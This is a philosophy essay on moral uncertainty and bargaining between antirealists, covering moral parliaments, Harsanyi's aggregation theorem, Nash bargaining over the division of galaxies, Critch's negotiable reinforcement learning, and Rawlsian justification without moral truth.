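Hana could assign seats to each theory according to the probability that she would accept it after reflection. She might find that she agrees with Ruth more as she reads more about suffering. She could instead assign seats by how strongly she is attached to each theory now, and she may still be most attached to the duties she grew up with. A third option is to use the probability that each theory is the moral truth. She thinks there is only a 10% chance that realism is true, but that if it is, the truth is probably something simple like Owen's view. Or she could assign seats by how many people hold each theory. With invented but reasonable numbers, these four methods would give the same three theories very different shares of the seats.

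| What the seats represent | Ruth's view | Owen's view | Duties first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Hana would accept it after reflection | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| Strength of her attachment now | 20 | 35 | 45 |
| Chance that it is the moral truth, if there is one | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Share of the population | 5 | 25 | 70 |

Before any deals, the campaign against settlement has a majority only if Hana looks to her reflective self, and keeping the farm has one only if she looks to the population.

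An antirealist can be right or wrong about what she would value after reflection, so her uncertainty about this is the closest she has to an ordinary credence. In *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor imagines someone reflecting in a comfortable mansion with a superintelligent AI adviser, which can simulate how her values would have developed if she had met the same ideas in another order. If every run ended with Ruth's view, Hana would have a clear answer. But there may be no unique set of idealised values, so the runs could end with different views. The 55% would then depend partly on Hana and partly on how somebody had designed the mansion. Loneliness or a desire for her companions' approval could change the outcome. Because the outside world would be on pause, she might also lose the sense of urgency that makes people care about preventing suffering.

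Gloor thinks that we partly discover our idealised values and partly create them by forming convictions. Hana can't estimate the probability of a conviction in the same way if she hasn't decided yet whether to form it. To the extent that her reflective values are there to discover, it isn't obvious that she should bargain between them now. She might do better to think longer before making any irreversible decision.

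Weighting views by attachment avoids these difficulties because Hana can consult her present feelings. But 45% of her attachment isn't a 45% chance of anything, so a parliament built on attachment balances her wants. Gloor suggests that a person who finds several moral views defensible and can't choose between them could use a parliament this way, as a makeshift remedy for indecision. Plant's argument about the religious conversion no longer applies, since none of Hana's options is likely to be worthless.

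Hana may also count the same feeling twice. In the original parliament, her credence in a theory determines how many seats it has, and the theory determines how much is at stake. If Hana gives Ruth's view 20 seats because suffering horrifies her, that same horror may also be why suffering gets a weight of 100 within the view. A realist can separate how likely a theory is from how bad suffering is according to that theory, but an antirealist would have to separate two aspects of how much she cares, and it is hard to see how she would measure them.

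If a view's seats stand for the probability that it is the moral truth, Hana, who gives realism a 10% chance, can fill only ten seats, with two for Ruth's view, six for Owen's and two for the duty view. If she leaves the other ninety empty, she bases her whole life on a possibility she thinks unlikely. Gloor calls this wagering on moral realism, and notes that some people do it because they feel their actions matter less without realism. The wager has little appeal for Ruth, who already cares intensely about suffering and would be neglecting it for something she doesn't believe in. If Hana instead gives the ninety seats to what she cares about, she must go back to reflection or attachment to fill them.

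Population share is the easiest to measure but the least like a credence. A realist might treat other people's opinions as evidence of moral truth, but for an antirealist they are at most evidence of what she might come to value, and they would be stronger evidence if they came from people like her. Ruth could know that 70% of humanity puts duties first without being at all unsure of her own view. If she gives them 70 seats anyway, she does so out of respect for them, not because the method for handling uncertainty requires it.

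Carlsmith's account of ethics as a way of deciding what to do helps explain why Hana doesn't have to choose one of these readings. Philosophers often treat intuitions like data points and look for the simplest curve that fits them. That makes sense if the intuitions are evidence of some hidden principle, but an antirealist has no reason to think they are. Carlsmith's example is three claims that seem right to many people: you must not let a nearby child drown to save an expensive suit, you may buy the suit instead of saving a distant child, and there is no important moral difference between the two cases. A realist concludes that one of these claims is false. An antirealist doesn't think there is a hidden fact to get wrong, but she still has to decide whether to buy the suit.

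On this account Hana's delegates represent ways she might live rather than hypotheses, and when she allots the seats she has already begun to decide among them. An antirealist can therefore use the parliament, but it constrains her less. Carlsmith describes the temptation to follow one's gut in each case and then draw whatever curve fits those judgments. Hana could do the same with seats, adding delegates to Ruth's side until it won. A realist who did this would be ignoring her evidence, while Hana would only be breaking a rule she had set herself. The parliament can therefore guide her only if she fixes the seats before she knows who will win.

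### From one head to many

Hana's reasons for listening to the delegates don't carry over to a parliament that includes everyone. Even if it is wise for one undecided person to let her theories bargain, a divided humanity would need other reasons to do the same.

Someone using a moral parliament listens to the delegates for Owen's view because she is drawn to that view herself. Ruth isn't drawn to it, so if she used the same method, she would give her own view all hundred seats and Owen's would get none. The method gives people a reason to respect theories they find plausible, but that isn't a reason to respect people whose theories they reject. Ruth needs another reason to give Owen a share of the decision, such as what she would lose by fighting him or a commitment to fairness.

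Imaginary delegates are also easier to control than real people. *Metanormative Methods*, by Rethink Priorities, quotes MacAskill's point that theories are not agents, so they can't hide their true rankings to win a vote, whereas Owen can. Hana can stipulate that her delegates believe a lottery will decide the vote, but real legislators would soon notice that the option with the most votes always won. In the case where 30 delegates from each side backed the compromise, a real party with 70 seats would have voted for its own favourite and got it. To give real legislators the same incentive to compromise, a global parliament would have to actually hold the lottery and accept the result even when it selected an option that almost everyone opposed.

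Bargaining suits groups better in one respect. Rethink Priorities finds it odd to picture one person's beliefs as controlling separate shares of her resources, but the members of a charity or a community often do control their own. Ruth and Owen also have a real disagreement point, meaning the outcome if they fail to agree, while Hana has to make one up. Power and threats therefore affect Ruth and Owen's bargain, though Hana could choose to ignore them in hers.

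People, unlike moral views, can also complain. Hana may feel some regret when her duty view loses a vote, but nobody has been defeated, whereas when Owen loses a vote, he loses something he hoped for and may ask why he had so few seats. Hana can justify how she divided the seats by citing her credences, but Ruth would have to give Owen an answer about his standing, which no fact about her own beliefs or feelings can provide.

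Ruth can't get the answer from the moral parliament either, because its designers took the idea from politics. Newberry and Ord describe their proposal as a small-scale version of the state, and concede that specifying it fully may be about as hard as working out how people should govern themselves.

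## Whether a bargain can carry out a moral theory

Suppose Ruth and Owen sign a treaty about the galaxy. A utilitarian who took no part in the talks finds that it divides the stars exactly as she would have. She might conclude that Ruth and Owen have put utilitarianism into effect, although neither of them is a utilitarian.

Owen might likewise eat lentils all week because they are cheap. His meals match what vegetarianism recommends, but he would buy sausages if they were cheaper. A canteen that never buys meat because its manager won't pay for a freezer would keep matching vegetarianism whatever happened to meat prices. Neither Owen nor the manager avoids meat for a vegetarian's reasons.

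A bargain can resemble a moral theory in three ways. Its outcome may match what the theory recommends. Its procedure may have the same form as the theory, so that the two would still agree if the options changed. Or the parties may choose the terms because the theory recommends them. Some well-known mathematical results make it easy to find a matching outcome and wrongly conclude that the procedure or the parties' reasons match the theory too.

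### Harsanyi's theorem

The mathematics goes back to Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (2025), Mill and Sidgwick took for granted that utilitarians should add up people's wellbeing. Harsanyi derived this from assumptions about risk.

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem for a fixed group of people and a set of lotteries over possible outcomes. It assumes that we can rank the lotteries by how good they are for each person, and also by how good they are overall. Each of these rankings must obey expected utility theory, which means that we can give every outcome a number and rank lotteries by their average. The remaining assumption is ex ante Pareto: a lottery that is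 at least as good for everyone is at least as good overall, and better overall if it is also better for someone. It follows that the overall ranking goes by a weighted sum of the individual numbers,

a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ,

in which every weight is positive.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the proof with fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, and we want to know how good it is to give Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry. In one coin toss, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In another, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob the strawberry. Each person has the same chances in both tosses, so the tosses are equally good. If a pair of coconuts counts as 0, the first toss is worth half the value of the apple and strawberry together, and the second is worth half the value of Ann's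 apple plus half the value of Bob's strawberry. The value of the pair is therefore the sum of the two. Ann's weight in that sum depends on how good it is, overall, to give her a banana while Bob gets a coconut.

Someone who cares about equality can object to the comparison of the two gambles, because the first always treats Ann and Bob much alike, while the second always gives one of them a coconut and the other a better fruit. Greaves notes that people who think equality is valuable in itself have a principled reason to reject the Pareto assumption for lotteries. People who think the assumption is nearly true can keep most of the conclusion, since *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that small violations of it lead to a ranking close to a weighted sum.

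Harsanyi's theorem concerns someone who ranks every possible lottery from a single point of view. Ruth and Owen have no shared ranking and only need to agree on one deal.

### The weights hidden in a deal

For a single deal, if the feasible set is convex, every Pareto efficient point in it maximises some weighted sum of the parties' scores. Because the set is convex, we can draw a straight line that touches its edge at that point and has the whole set on one side. We can then choose weights that give every point on the line the same sum, and no feasible deal has a higher one.

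If the set of options isn't convex, an efficient option may not maximize any weighted sum of the two people's ratings. Suppose Ruth and Owen can't gamble and have only three options, rated 100 and 0, 0 and 100, and 40 and 40, with Ruth's rating first. The third option is efficient, but no weights that add up to 1 would select it, because it would always score 40 and one of the others would score at least 50. If they could toss a coin between the first two options, each would expect 50, and the third would no longer be efficient.

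For the ecologists and welfarists, we can read the weights off the slope of the curve E = 100 − W²/100. At any point on it, one more point for the welfarists costs the ecologists about W/50 points. If a deal maximises aW + (1 − a)E, a small shift along the curve must leave the sum unchanged, so a = (1 − a)W/50. That gives

a = W/(50 + W).

With the odds at 80 to 20 in the ecologists' favour, Nash's solution was at W = 33.3, so the weight on W is a = 33.3/83.3 = 0.40, and the deal maximises 0.40W + 0.60E. Other deals on the curve maximise sums with different weights.

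| Deal | W and E | Implied weights on W and E |
|---|---|---|
| Ecologists take everything | 0 and 100 | 0 and 1 |
| Nash at 20–80 odds, after the ecologists' threat | 30.6 and 90.6 | 0.38 and 0.62 |
| Nash at 20–80 odds | 33.3 and 88.9 | 0.40 and 0.60 |
| Nash at even odds | 60.8 and 63.1 | 0.55 and 0.45 |

Maximising a weighted sum isn't enough to make a deal utilitarian, because all of these deals do that, including the one in which the welfarists get nothing. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, uses the same fact about convex sets to study a machine that acts for two parties. He points out that a machine that serves one party and ignores the other is Pareto efficient, though nobody would expect two nations to agree to build it. We can infer from the existence of weights that a deal is Pareto efficient, but not that anyone weighed the two sides' interests properly.

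The weights in the table also appear only once the bargaining is over. At a Nash solution, they are the weights that make the two sides' weighted gains equal. At 20–80 odds, the welfarists gained 13.3 and the ecologists 8.9, so weights of 0.40 and 0.60 bring both gains to 5.3. At even odds, the welfarists' weight is above a half because of the shape of the curve, though nobody decided that welfarists matter more. When the ecologists made their threat, the welfarists' weight fell from 0.40 to 0.38. A utilitarian would find it very odd to say that a threat had made the welfarists' satisfaction less important.

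Unlike a real utilitarian, bargainers don't keep the same weights when the options change. In the simpler feasible set, where W and E could total at most 120 and neither could exceed 100, Nash's rule gave W = 30 and E = 90 at the same odds. Keeping the earlier weights of 0.40 and 0.60 would instead lead to W = 20 and E = 100, which gives the welfarists no more than they could expect from the race. So a Nash bargain can match weighted utilitarianism in each deal without having the same form, because the matching weights change from deal to deal.

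The weights also depend on the units. If we score the welfarists from 0 to 200, the same deal at 20–80 odds maximises a sum with weights of 0.25 and 0.75. If we instead choose units in which each side's gain is 1, the deal maximises the equally weighted sum of gains and the gains are equal, so a utilitarian and an egalitarian could both say that it follows their theory. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that the weights in Harsanyi's theorem can disappear in the same way, since the unit of each person's scale is arbitrary. Equal weights are meaningful only if we fix the units before looking at the deal.

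Adding up the parties' values and then maximising the total is also risky. Tomasik discusses a suggestion by Adrian Hutter to represent each set of values as an arrow, longer if its supporters are more powerful, and add the arrows together. If the paperclip-maker has twice the staple-maker's power, the sum points two parts towards paperclips and one part towards staples, which Tomasik reads as a two-to-one split of the matter. But a machine that took the sum as its own values would value a paperclip twice as much as a staple, and so would make only paperclips. The staple-maker would be much better off with a treaty that guaranteed it a third of the matter.

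### When the parties expect different things

So far, the two sides have agreed about the facts, but Critch considers parties who don't. Alice and Bob own a robot that will soon find a cake, and it can give the whole cake to one of them or split it. Each rates a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance the cake will look red to the robot's sensors and a 10% chance it will look green. Bob thinks the opposite, and each knows what the other believes.

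Alice and Bob could tell the robot to split the cake, which is worth 20 to each of them. Both would prefer to give Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green, since each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. A robot that maximised a sum of their utilities with fixed weights couldn't carry out this plan. If Alice's weight were between one third and two thirds, it would split the cake whatever colour it saw. With a higher weight it would give her the whole cake, and with a lower one it would give Bob the whole cake.

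Critch proves that an efficient policy must use each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party, and must multiply each party's weight by the probability that party had assigned to the robot's observations. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, the ratio of their weights becomes 0.9 to 0.1, and Alice gets the cake. If they had agreed about the colour, both weights would have changed by the same factor, and the robot could have maximised a sum of their utilities with fixed weights, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

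Suppose Ruth and Owen start with equal weights and disagree about what an experiment on a new kind of artificial mind will show. Ruth thinks there is an 80% chance it will show that such minds suffer, and Owen puts the chance at 20%. If the experiment shows suffering, an efficient treaty will from then on count all of Owen's wishes a quarter as much as Ruth's, even his wishes about star systems where nobody plans to build such minds. Both were glad to make this bet beforehand, but hardly any moral theory would count a person's interests for less for making a bad forecast.

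Real parties would probably bet less than this. Critch assumes that each side knows what the other believes and doesn't want to change its mind. If Owen had read studies that Ruth hadn't, she would treat his confidence as evidence, and their beliefs would move closer together.

Critch also gives the shifting weights a second interpretation, in which the same algebra describes a single mind that thinks either Ruth or Owen is right about both the facts and the values. As evidence comes in, this mind becomes more confident that one of them is right and acts more on that person's values. Critch calls the assumed link between facts and values a fiction, but suggests that updating in this way might feel like "finding an answer" to a moral question. A machine that carried out a treaty between two antirealists could therefore make the same choices as a moral realist who was gradually discovering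 the truth.

### What the sums add up

Even with fixed weights and agreed facts, a sum of utilities may not be a sum of wellbeing. The numbers in Harsanyi's theorem are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which come from a ranking of lotteries. Amartya Sen objected that they needn't measure how well off anyone is. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) quotes him as saying that the theorem "does not yield utilitarianism as such – only linearity".

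Suppose wellbeing has a scale of its own, but risk is so bad for people that each person's utility from an outcome is the square root of their wellbeing in it. One policy gives Ann a wellbeing of 100 and Bob 0, and another gives them 36 each. A classical utilitarian prefers the first policy, because total wellbeing is 100 under it and 72 under the second. But Harsanyi's sum of utilities, with equal weights, is higher under the second policy, because 6 + 6 is more than 10 + 0.

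John Weymark added that even the linearity depends on which numbers we choose to represent utility. If we replace every utility u with eᵘ, each person's ranking and the overall ranking stay the same, but the sum becomes a product. Weymark thought expected utility theory does not require us to prefer either form. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), he acknowledged that Broome and Risse had noticed a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he found their proposal unsatisfactory.

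Fleurbaey and Mongin defend Harsanyi by starting with an observer who ranks riskless outcomes by total wellbeing. They assume that she can extend this ranking to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. They prove that, if the options are varied enough, her measures of wellbeing must also be von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Anyone else who meets the conditions must then maximise a weighted sum of wellbeing. The argument relies heavily on the assumption, which rules out cases like the one with square roots, and a critic who thinks such cases possible can reject it. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) similarly finds that one of Harsanyi's axioms is strong enough to make two very different notions of utility coincide.

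Greaves thinks the dispute is mostly about words. Before decision theory, people could say that one life was better than another, but it was unclear what made one improvement twice as large as another. Harsanyi used attitudes to risk to make this precise. If "wellbeing" had no definite scale before that, he didn't leave out some other quantity that utilitarians had been adding up. This seems a good defence against anyone who can't say where their own scale comes from.

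Greaves nevertheless accepts that the theorem supports at most weighted utilitarianism, because utilities derived from separate individual rankings have no common unit. Later theorems get equal weights by adding an axiom of anonymity, which says roughly that it makes no difference who is who. Anonymity is a moral principle, and the ecologists' 80% chance of winning a race doesn't support it.

Ruth and Owen's scores are even worse measures of wellbeing than Ann and Bob's. When Ruth rates a future at 100, she means that it goes as she wants, though she will be dead for nearly all of it. Adding her score to Owen's gives total wellbeing only if people are better off whenever the world is as they would like, even if they never find out, which a hedonist would deny.

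### Bargaining and preference utilitarianism

This suggests comparing bargains with preference utilitarianism instead. On that view, the best outcome is the one that satisfies preferences most overall, counting equally strong preferences equally. Neither preference utilitarians nor bargainers need to know whose values are correct, and both will sacrifice one person's weak preference to satisfy another's strong one. The welfarists did this when they offered to start with the insects the ecologists cared about least.

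Unlike a bargain, preference utilitarianism gives no extra weight to the preferences of those likely to win a war. It also requires comparing the strength of different people's preferences, which Nash's rule avoids. The parties could remove much of this difference by bargaining as equals and agreeing on a common unit for preference strength, but they would still have to decide whose preferences count.

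A preference utilitarian will usually count a hen's wish to leave her cage, but that wish affects a bargain only if one of the parties cares about it. A bargain also reflects any wish backed by enough power, including a wish to see one's enemies suffer, which many preference utilitarians would leave out. Some of them count only people's preferences about their own lives. They would ignore both Ruth's wish for empty star systems and Owen's wish for full ones, and ask what the inhabitants wanted.

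The two also differ when new people could be created. Harsanyi's theorem assumes a fixed population, so it can't be used to decide how many people to create. Suppose Ruth and Owen could leave a star system empty, which would satisfy Ruth at 100 and Owen at 0. Or they could fill it with a thousand settlers, which would satisfy Owen at 60, Ruth at 0 and each settler at 1. If only Ruth's and Owen's preferences count, they should leave the system empty, by a total of 100 to 60. If the settlers' preferences count as well, they should fill it, by 1,060 to 100. If the goal is the highest average satisfaction among everyone who ever exists, they should leave it empty, by 50 to about 1.

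Preference utilitarians disagree about which of these calculations is right. Ruth and Owen's bargain doesn't settle this, because its terms depend on their own preferences and on what each could get without a deal. If Owen became stronger, the system would be more likely to fill up, for reasons unrelated to the settlers' preferences.

### Leaving the distant galaxies to a minority

A bargain can still give a moral theory enormous practical influence. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a deal in which the majority keeps the Milky Way for a familiar kind of good life, while a minority of total utilitarians, who want the greatest total wellbeing, gets every other reachable galaxy.

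Suppose there are a billion reachable galaxies. The majority rates having all of them at 100 and having only the Milky Way at 99.9. The minority are total utilitarians, whose values are linear, so they rate each galaxy at a ten-millionth of a point. If the two groups raced for control, the majority would have a 99% chance of winning, so the race is worth 99 to the majority and 1 to the minority. If the majority instead took the Milky Way and the minority took the rest, the division would be worth 99.9 to the majority and very nearly 100 to the minority.

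Nash's rule produces this division. If the majority took a tenth of the distant galaxies as well, its gain would rise by about 1%, from 0.9 to 0.91, but the minority's gain would fall by about 10%, so the product of the two gains would be smaller. A group with 1% of the power therefore ends up running nearly all of the accessible universe, even though 99% of people may think its theory is false.

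The deal lies at a sharp corner of the feasible set, so any weight on the minority's score from about 0.1% to well over 99.9% would select it. The weights behind the deal are therefore almost uninformative. The deal also comes very close to what each group recommends. A total utilitarian would also like to rebuild the Milky Way, but that would add only a billionth to the total, and the majority has nearly everything it wanted. If matching a theory's recommendations were enough to carry it out, the deal would have carried out two incompatible theories.

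The two groups also sign for different reasons. The majority gives up galaxies it has little use for, and only the total utilitarians act on total utilitarianism, in the galaxies they receive. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish between wanting a particular thing that you think best, such as helping the poor, and wanting to do whatever is best. They hope that some of the parties will want to do whatever is best and will have found the correct theory, so that trade gives them vast resources to carry it out. An antirealist like Smart could just want as much happiness as possible, and he would run the distant galaxies in the same way. Whether he would have to believe the theory to act on it is a separate question.

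The division depends on how much the majority cares about the distant galaxies. If its chance of winning were 99.95%, it would expect 99.95 from a race, so it would turn down the Milky Way alone. Under Nash's rule, it would also get about three quarters of the distant galaxies. The total utilitarians would get the other quarter, which is still 500 times their share of the power. A majority certain to win would have no reason of this kind to leave them anything, and a majority that found their plans distasteful might vote to forbid those plans.

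A theory also needs at least one supporter among the bargainers. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that this is less likely when few people have power. If one person in a thousand holds a theory and ten people chosen at random control the future, the chance that any of the ten holds it is only about 1%. If ten thousand people share control, at least one of them almost certainly does.

The most serious difficulty arises when several groups have linear values and want different things. Suppose ten equally strong groups compete for the distant galaxies. One wants to fill them with serene minds, another with ecstatic ones, and a third with shrines to its founder. If each group thinks the others' projects are worthless, each gets a tenth of the galaxies and a score of about 10. Two groups could do better by pooling their galaxies and using a single design that served both. If each rated that design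 at 80% of its ideal, each would score about 16. But Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that linear values will often be resource-compatible in this way.

Altruists would also have many selfish rivals. Moorhouse and MacAskill's rough guess is that altruists would make up only one in a hundred of the people with nearly linear values. If that is right, and the distant galaxies were divided in proportion to each group's numbers, altruists of every kind would together get about 1% of them. Total utilitarians who agreed about which experiences are best would get less.

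Ruth would be in a worse position than any of these groups, because she regards other people's galaxies as worse than worthless. She values each ordinary inhabited system at −102, and keeping her own tenth of the galaxies empty does nothing to offset the rest. No division of territory can come close to carrying out her values. She would do better to trade her galaxies for a promise about how the others design their minds. If they all used the gentler design, she would value every inhabited system at 40, whoever owned it.

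## Justifying a procedure without claiming moral truth

Suppose Ruth and Owen agree that everyone will use the gentler design of minds, and that they will settle their remaining disputes by bargaining as equals. At a public meeting, a stranger asks Ruth whether these terms are just. She would like the stranger to sign too, but as an antirealist she hesitates to call them just. If she says no, the stranger will wonder why she is recommending them.

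### Political, not metaphysical

In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (1985) addressed a similar problem on the scale of a country. Citizens of a democracy disagree about God, the good life and the nature of morality, but must live under the same laws. Rawls proposed two principles for their institutions. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they are attached to positions open to all and benefit the worst off most. He offered this conception "not as a conception of justice that is true" but as a possible basis for free agreement between equal citizens.

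On this view, we justify something to people who disagree with us, so we have to start from premises they also accept, at least for the purpose of reaching an agreement. Rawls starts from settled convictions, such as the rejection of slavery, and from other ideas in the public culture of democracies. He takes no side between realists and subjectivists about value because he thinks a state could not settle their dispute without using force against people's basic liberties, not because he thinks the dispute is unimportant.

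Rawls hoped for an overlapping consensus, in which citizens support the same principles for different reasons. One citizen might support the two principles because her faith teaches toleration, and another because he follows Kant or Mill. A third might have no wider doctrine and simply think that the values behind the principles normally outweigh other values. Rawls contrasts this with a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only because of the current balance of power. The deal that the ecologists and welfarists reached at odds of 80 to 20 was a modus vivendi, since one side or the other would want new terms as soon as the odds changed.

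Ruth can borrow much of this, even though she denies moral truth and Rawls takes no position on it. She should probably leave her metaethics out of the treaty's preamble, because a devout neighbour couldn't sign a document that denied moral truth. Rawls also thought an overlapping consensus would be far more stable than one based on scepticism and indifference towards moral values. That needn't count against Ruth, because she cares deeply about suffering despite her scepticism about moral truth.

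An antirealist would find it harder to borrow Rawls's starting point to justify a procedure for dividing the long-run future. Rawls drew on the traditions of constitutional democracies and left open whether his conception could extend to other kinds of society. No society has a tradition of dividing galaxies, and some of the people who want a share may never have lived in a democracy.

### Three reasons to bring truth back

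The philosopher Joseph Raz replied in 1990 that Rawls could not avoid claiming truth. Raz argued that recommending a theory of justice for our society means recommending it as true, reasonable or valid. If Rawls answers that his theory suits us because it brings stability and unity, he is treating them as the values that make a theory of justice true for us.

In *The Insularity of the Reasonable*, Estlund (1998) thinks that Raz conflates truth with legitimacy. In Estlund's sense, a theory of justice is legitimate if citizens are normally obliged to obey laws that accord with it, or if the state may enforce those laws. Suppose a class of children can agree on only one set of moral rules, which are slightly wrong, and their teacher tells them to follow those rules. The children could be obliged to follow the rules, but that wouldn't make the rules true.

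Similarly, lawyers on both sides of a trial can reason from stipulated facts that neither side believes. An official who doubts that smoking causes cancer can still justify a regulation by citing an agency's finding that it does, if a higher rule makes policies based on the agency's findings legitimate. Estlund calls such a rule an authorising doctrine. Ruth and Owen's treaty could include one that directed its administrators to apply total utilitarianism wherever the text was silent. The administrators could do so without believing that total utilitarianism was true.

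But Estlund argues that the authorising doctrine can't get all its authority from itself. Rawls's doctrine is roughly that political justifications may use only premises acceptable to all reasonable citizens. If we say that reasonable citizens should have this veto because they all accept the arrangement, other groups could defend their own veto in the same way. The Branch Davidians, a religious sect, might all agree that a premise needs the approval of every Branch Davidian and of nobody else. Redheads probably couldn't use this defence, because many of them would think it absurd to give redheads a veto. But any number of groups could use it, and each would deny the veto to all the others.

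Estlund concludes that a political liberal has to say that one of these doctrines is true and the others are not, but that nothing else in the theory needs a claim to truth. The required claim is only to truth in what Estlund calls the minimal sense. In this sense, "murder is wrong" is true if and only if murder is wrong, so anyone who sincerely says that murder is wrong has already claimed that the statement is true.

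Joshua Cohen's objection is about thinking rather than obligation. Citizens who discuss politics have beliefs and make assertions, and to believe or assert something is to believe or assert that it is true. As Siscoe and Schaefer explain in *Incoherent but Reasonable*, Cohen wants public debate to use a notion of truth that consists of this platitude and a few others: true beliefs present things as they are, a belief can be justified without being true, and truth matters in a way that justification doesn't. Someone could accept these platitudes without having a theory of what truth is. According to a review of the essay collection *Truth and Democracy*, Cohen's notion would let a citizen say, "Both our views are reasonable but mine has the advantage of being true".

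### Which objections trouble an antirealist?

Ruth can grant most of what Cohen wants, because she doesn't reject truth in general. She thinks it is true that Owen has signed the treaty and that the gentler design causes less suffering. She would contradict herself only if she believed the terms were just while denying that this was true. If she is an error theorist, she can avoid this by not believing that they are just.

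Raz's objection applies to Ruth only if she recommends the terms as just. A solicitor can recommend a divorce settlement as the best her client is likely to get, without calling it just. Ruth can recommend the treaty on the same grounds, but that still won't answer the stranger.

Estlund's argument is more difficult for the error theorist. He holds that no procedure can create obligations or justify coercion unless the principle behind it is true. An error theorist can agree and conclude that the treaty creates no moral obligations and is a plan that its parties want to carry out.

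That may be enough for the parties, but not for a sect that never signed and recognises only its own members' consent. If Ruth helps to enforce the treaty against the sect, she can say only that she cares about the consent of everyone affected, whereas a realist could say that the sect is wrong about whose consent matters. If she is a subjectivist, she can add that the terms are fair by her standards, but the sect can reply that its own rule is right by its standards. She has to choose between the self-approving groups that worried Estlund without any truth to settle which is right. This is a loss for anyone who hoped to show the sect its mistake, but a smaller one for Ruth, who never thought she could show even Owen that he was mistaken.

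Siscoe and Schaefer defend Rawls's silence about truth. For Rawls, a reasonable person is willing to propose and keep fair terms and to tolerate other views because the questions are hard. Ayer could do all that while denying that political claims are true or false. Siscoe and Schaefer think that even if Ayer's position were incoherent, it would be preposterous to exclude a cooperative, law-abiding philosopher from the political consensus because her theory is flawed.

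They also rely on what Rawls called publicity, the requirement that all reasonable citizens be able to endorse the published case for their institutions. A preamble stating that a moral truth makes the treaty binding would therefore exclude Ayer, just as Ruth's denial would exclude the devout neighbour. *Disagreement, Public Reason, and Epistemic Abstinence*, a recent defence of Rawls's approach, argues for also avoiding claims about how far disagreement should lower people's confidence in their own views. These arguments give the other signatories a good reason to accept Ruth as a partner. They leave open what she should say to the stranger, and antirealists have several possible answers.

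### Accepting a theory without believing it

One answer comes from the philosophy of science. As Baumann explains in *A New Position in Metaethics*, Bas van Fraassen thinks that accepting a scientific theory requires believing only that it is empirically adequate, meaning that it gets the observable phenomena right. The rest of acceptance is a commitment to use the theory's framework and to deal with new phenomena inside it. A scientist can therefore accept a theory about electrons, which nobody can see with the naked eye, while remaining agnostic about them. Scientific realists, by contrast, hold that anyone who accepts such a theory believes that it is true.

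Baumann develops a counterpart in ethics called constructive deonticism, on which people who accept a moral theory believe its verdicts about which acts are right or wrong, but not its explanation of why they are. For example, a lawyer might campaign for an important need to become a human right while remaining agnostic about whether human rights exist. She thinks that people really ought to meet the need and that the human rights system is good at getting needs met. People might also use different theories for different problems. Baumann cites Suikkanen's suggestion that consequentialism is more useful for thinking about climate policy and contractualism for broken promises.

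Constructive deonticism keeps too much moral truth for Ruth's purposes. The lawyer still has to believe that people ought to meet the need, and the view counts as moral realism on the usual definitions, although Baumann thinks it is closer in spirit to antirealism. It also assumes that the best moral theories give the same verdicts about what to do and differ only in their explanations, whereas Ruth and Owen disagree about every ordinary star system. Baumann, who endorses the view only tentatively, worries that it may be unstable, because if we have reason to doubt all the theories, it isn't clear why their agreement should make us more confident of the verdicts.

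Ruth could loosen the idea further by making acceptance of total utilitarianism, for the purposes of the treaty, require only the belief that the theory would produce terms the signatories would keep supporting. This is an ordinary factual claim that a survey could help test. The rest of acceptance would be a commitment to apply the theory. For example, if engineers invented a kind of mind that the treaty didn't mention, the administrators would work out what total utilitarianism implied about it and act accordingly.

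This match between a bargain and a moral theory would not be a coincidence, because the administrators would keep following the theory when the options changed. So a bargain can put a moral theory into effect even if nobody claims that the theory is true, as long as the parties accept it in this sense. The parties would first have to specify the theory in some detail, including what counts as pleasure, but they could then agree about what it implied without agreeing about whether it was true. Van Fraassen observed that a fundamentalist, an atheist and an agnostic can similarly agree about what a religious text entails.

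Van Fraassen's scientist is agnostic about electrons, but an error theorist about ethics is more like the atheist. J. L. Mackie argued in the first part of a book that no moral claim is true, then spent much of the rest on how people should live. On the last page he wrote of a "useful fiction". Moral fictionalists have developed this idea, some arguing that people already use moral language as a kind of fiction and others that people should start. Ruth could then call the terms just, as a Londoner might tell a tourist that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street.

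But the tourist probably knows that Holmes is a character, while the stranger will probably think Ruth means what she says. The fiction may also fail when she most needs it. If she gained an 80% chance of winning everything, she might remember that the justice of equal terms was make-believe. Richard Joyce, whose version of fictionalism Baumann calls promising, thinks that a habit of moral thinking can help people resist temptation. That seems plausible for someone tempted to shoplift, who would probably regret it later, but less so for someone who could take a galaxy once and never face the consequences.

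### "True" in a smaller sense

Ruth could instead sincerely answer yes to the stranger. Simon Blackburn, the best-known quasi-realist, tries to explain why expressivists may still talk much as realists do. Siscoe and Schaefer note that his later work adopts a minimal theory of truth. On such a theory, saying "it is true that cruelty is wrong" adds nothing of substance to saying "cruelty is wrong". If Ruth's attitudes entitle her to say that cruelty is wrong, they also entitle her to say that this is true.

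On this view, she can tell the stranger that the terms are just and that it is true that they are just. This fully meets Estlund's demand, because he asked only for sincere assertion. He expected noncognitivists to be able to meet it, and ruled out only a more radical sceptic who won't endorse any normative claim.

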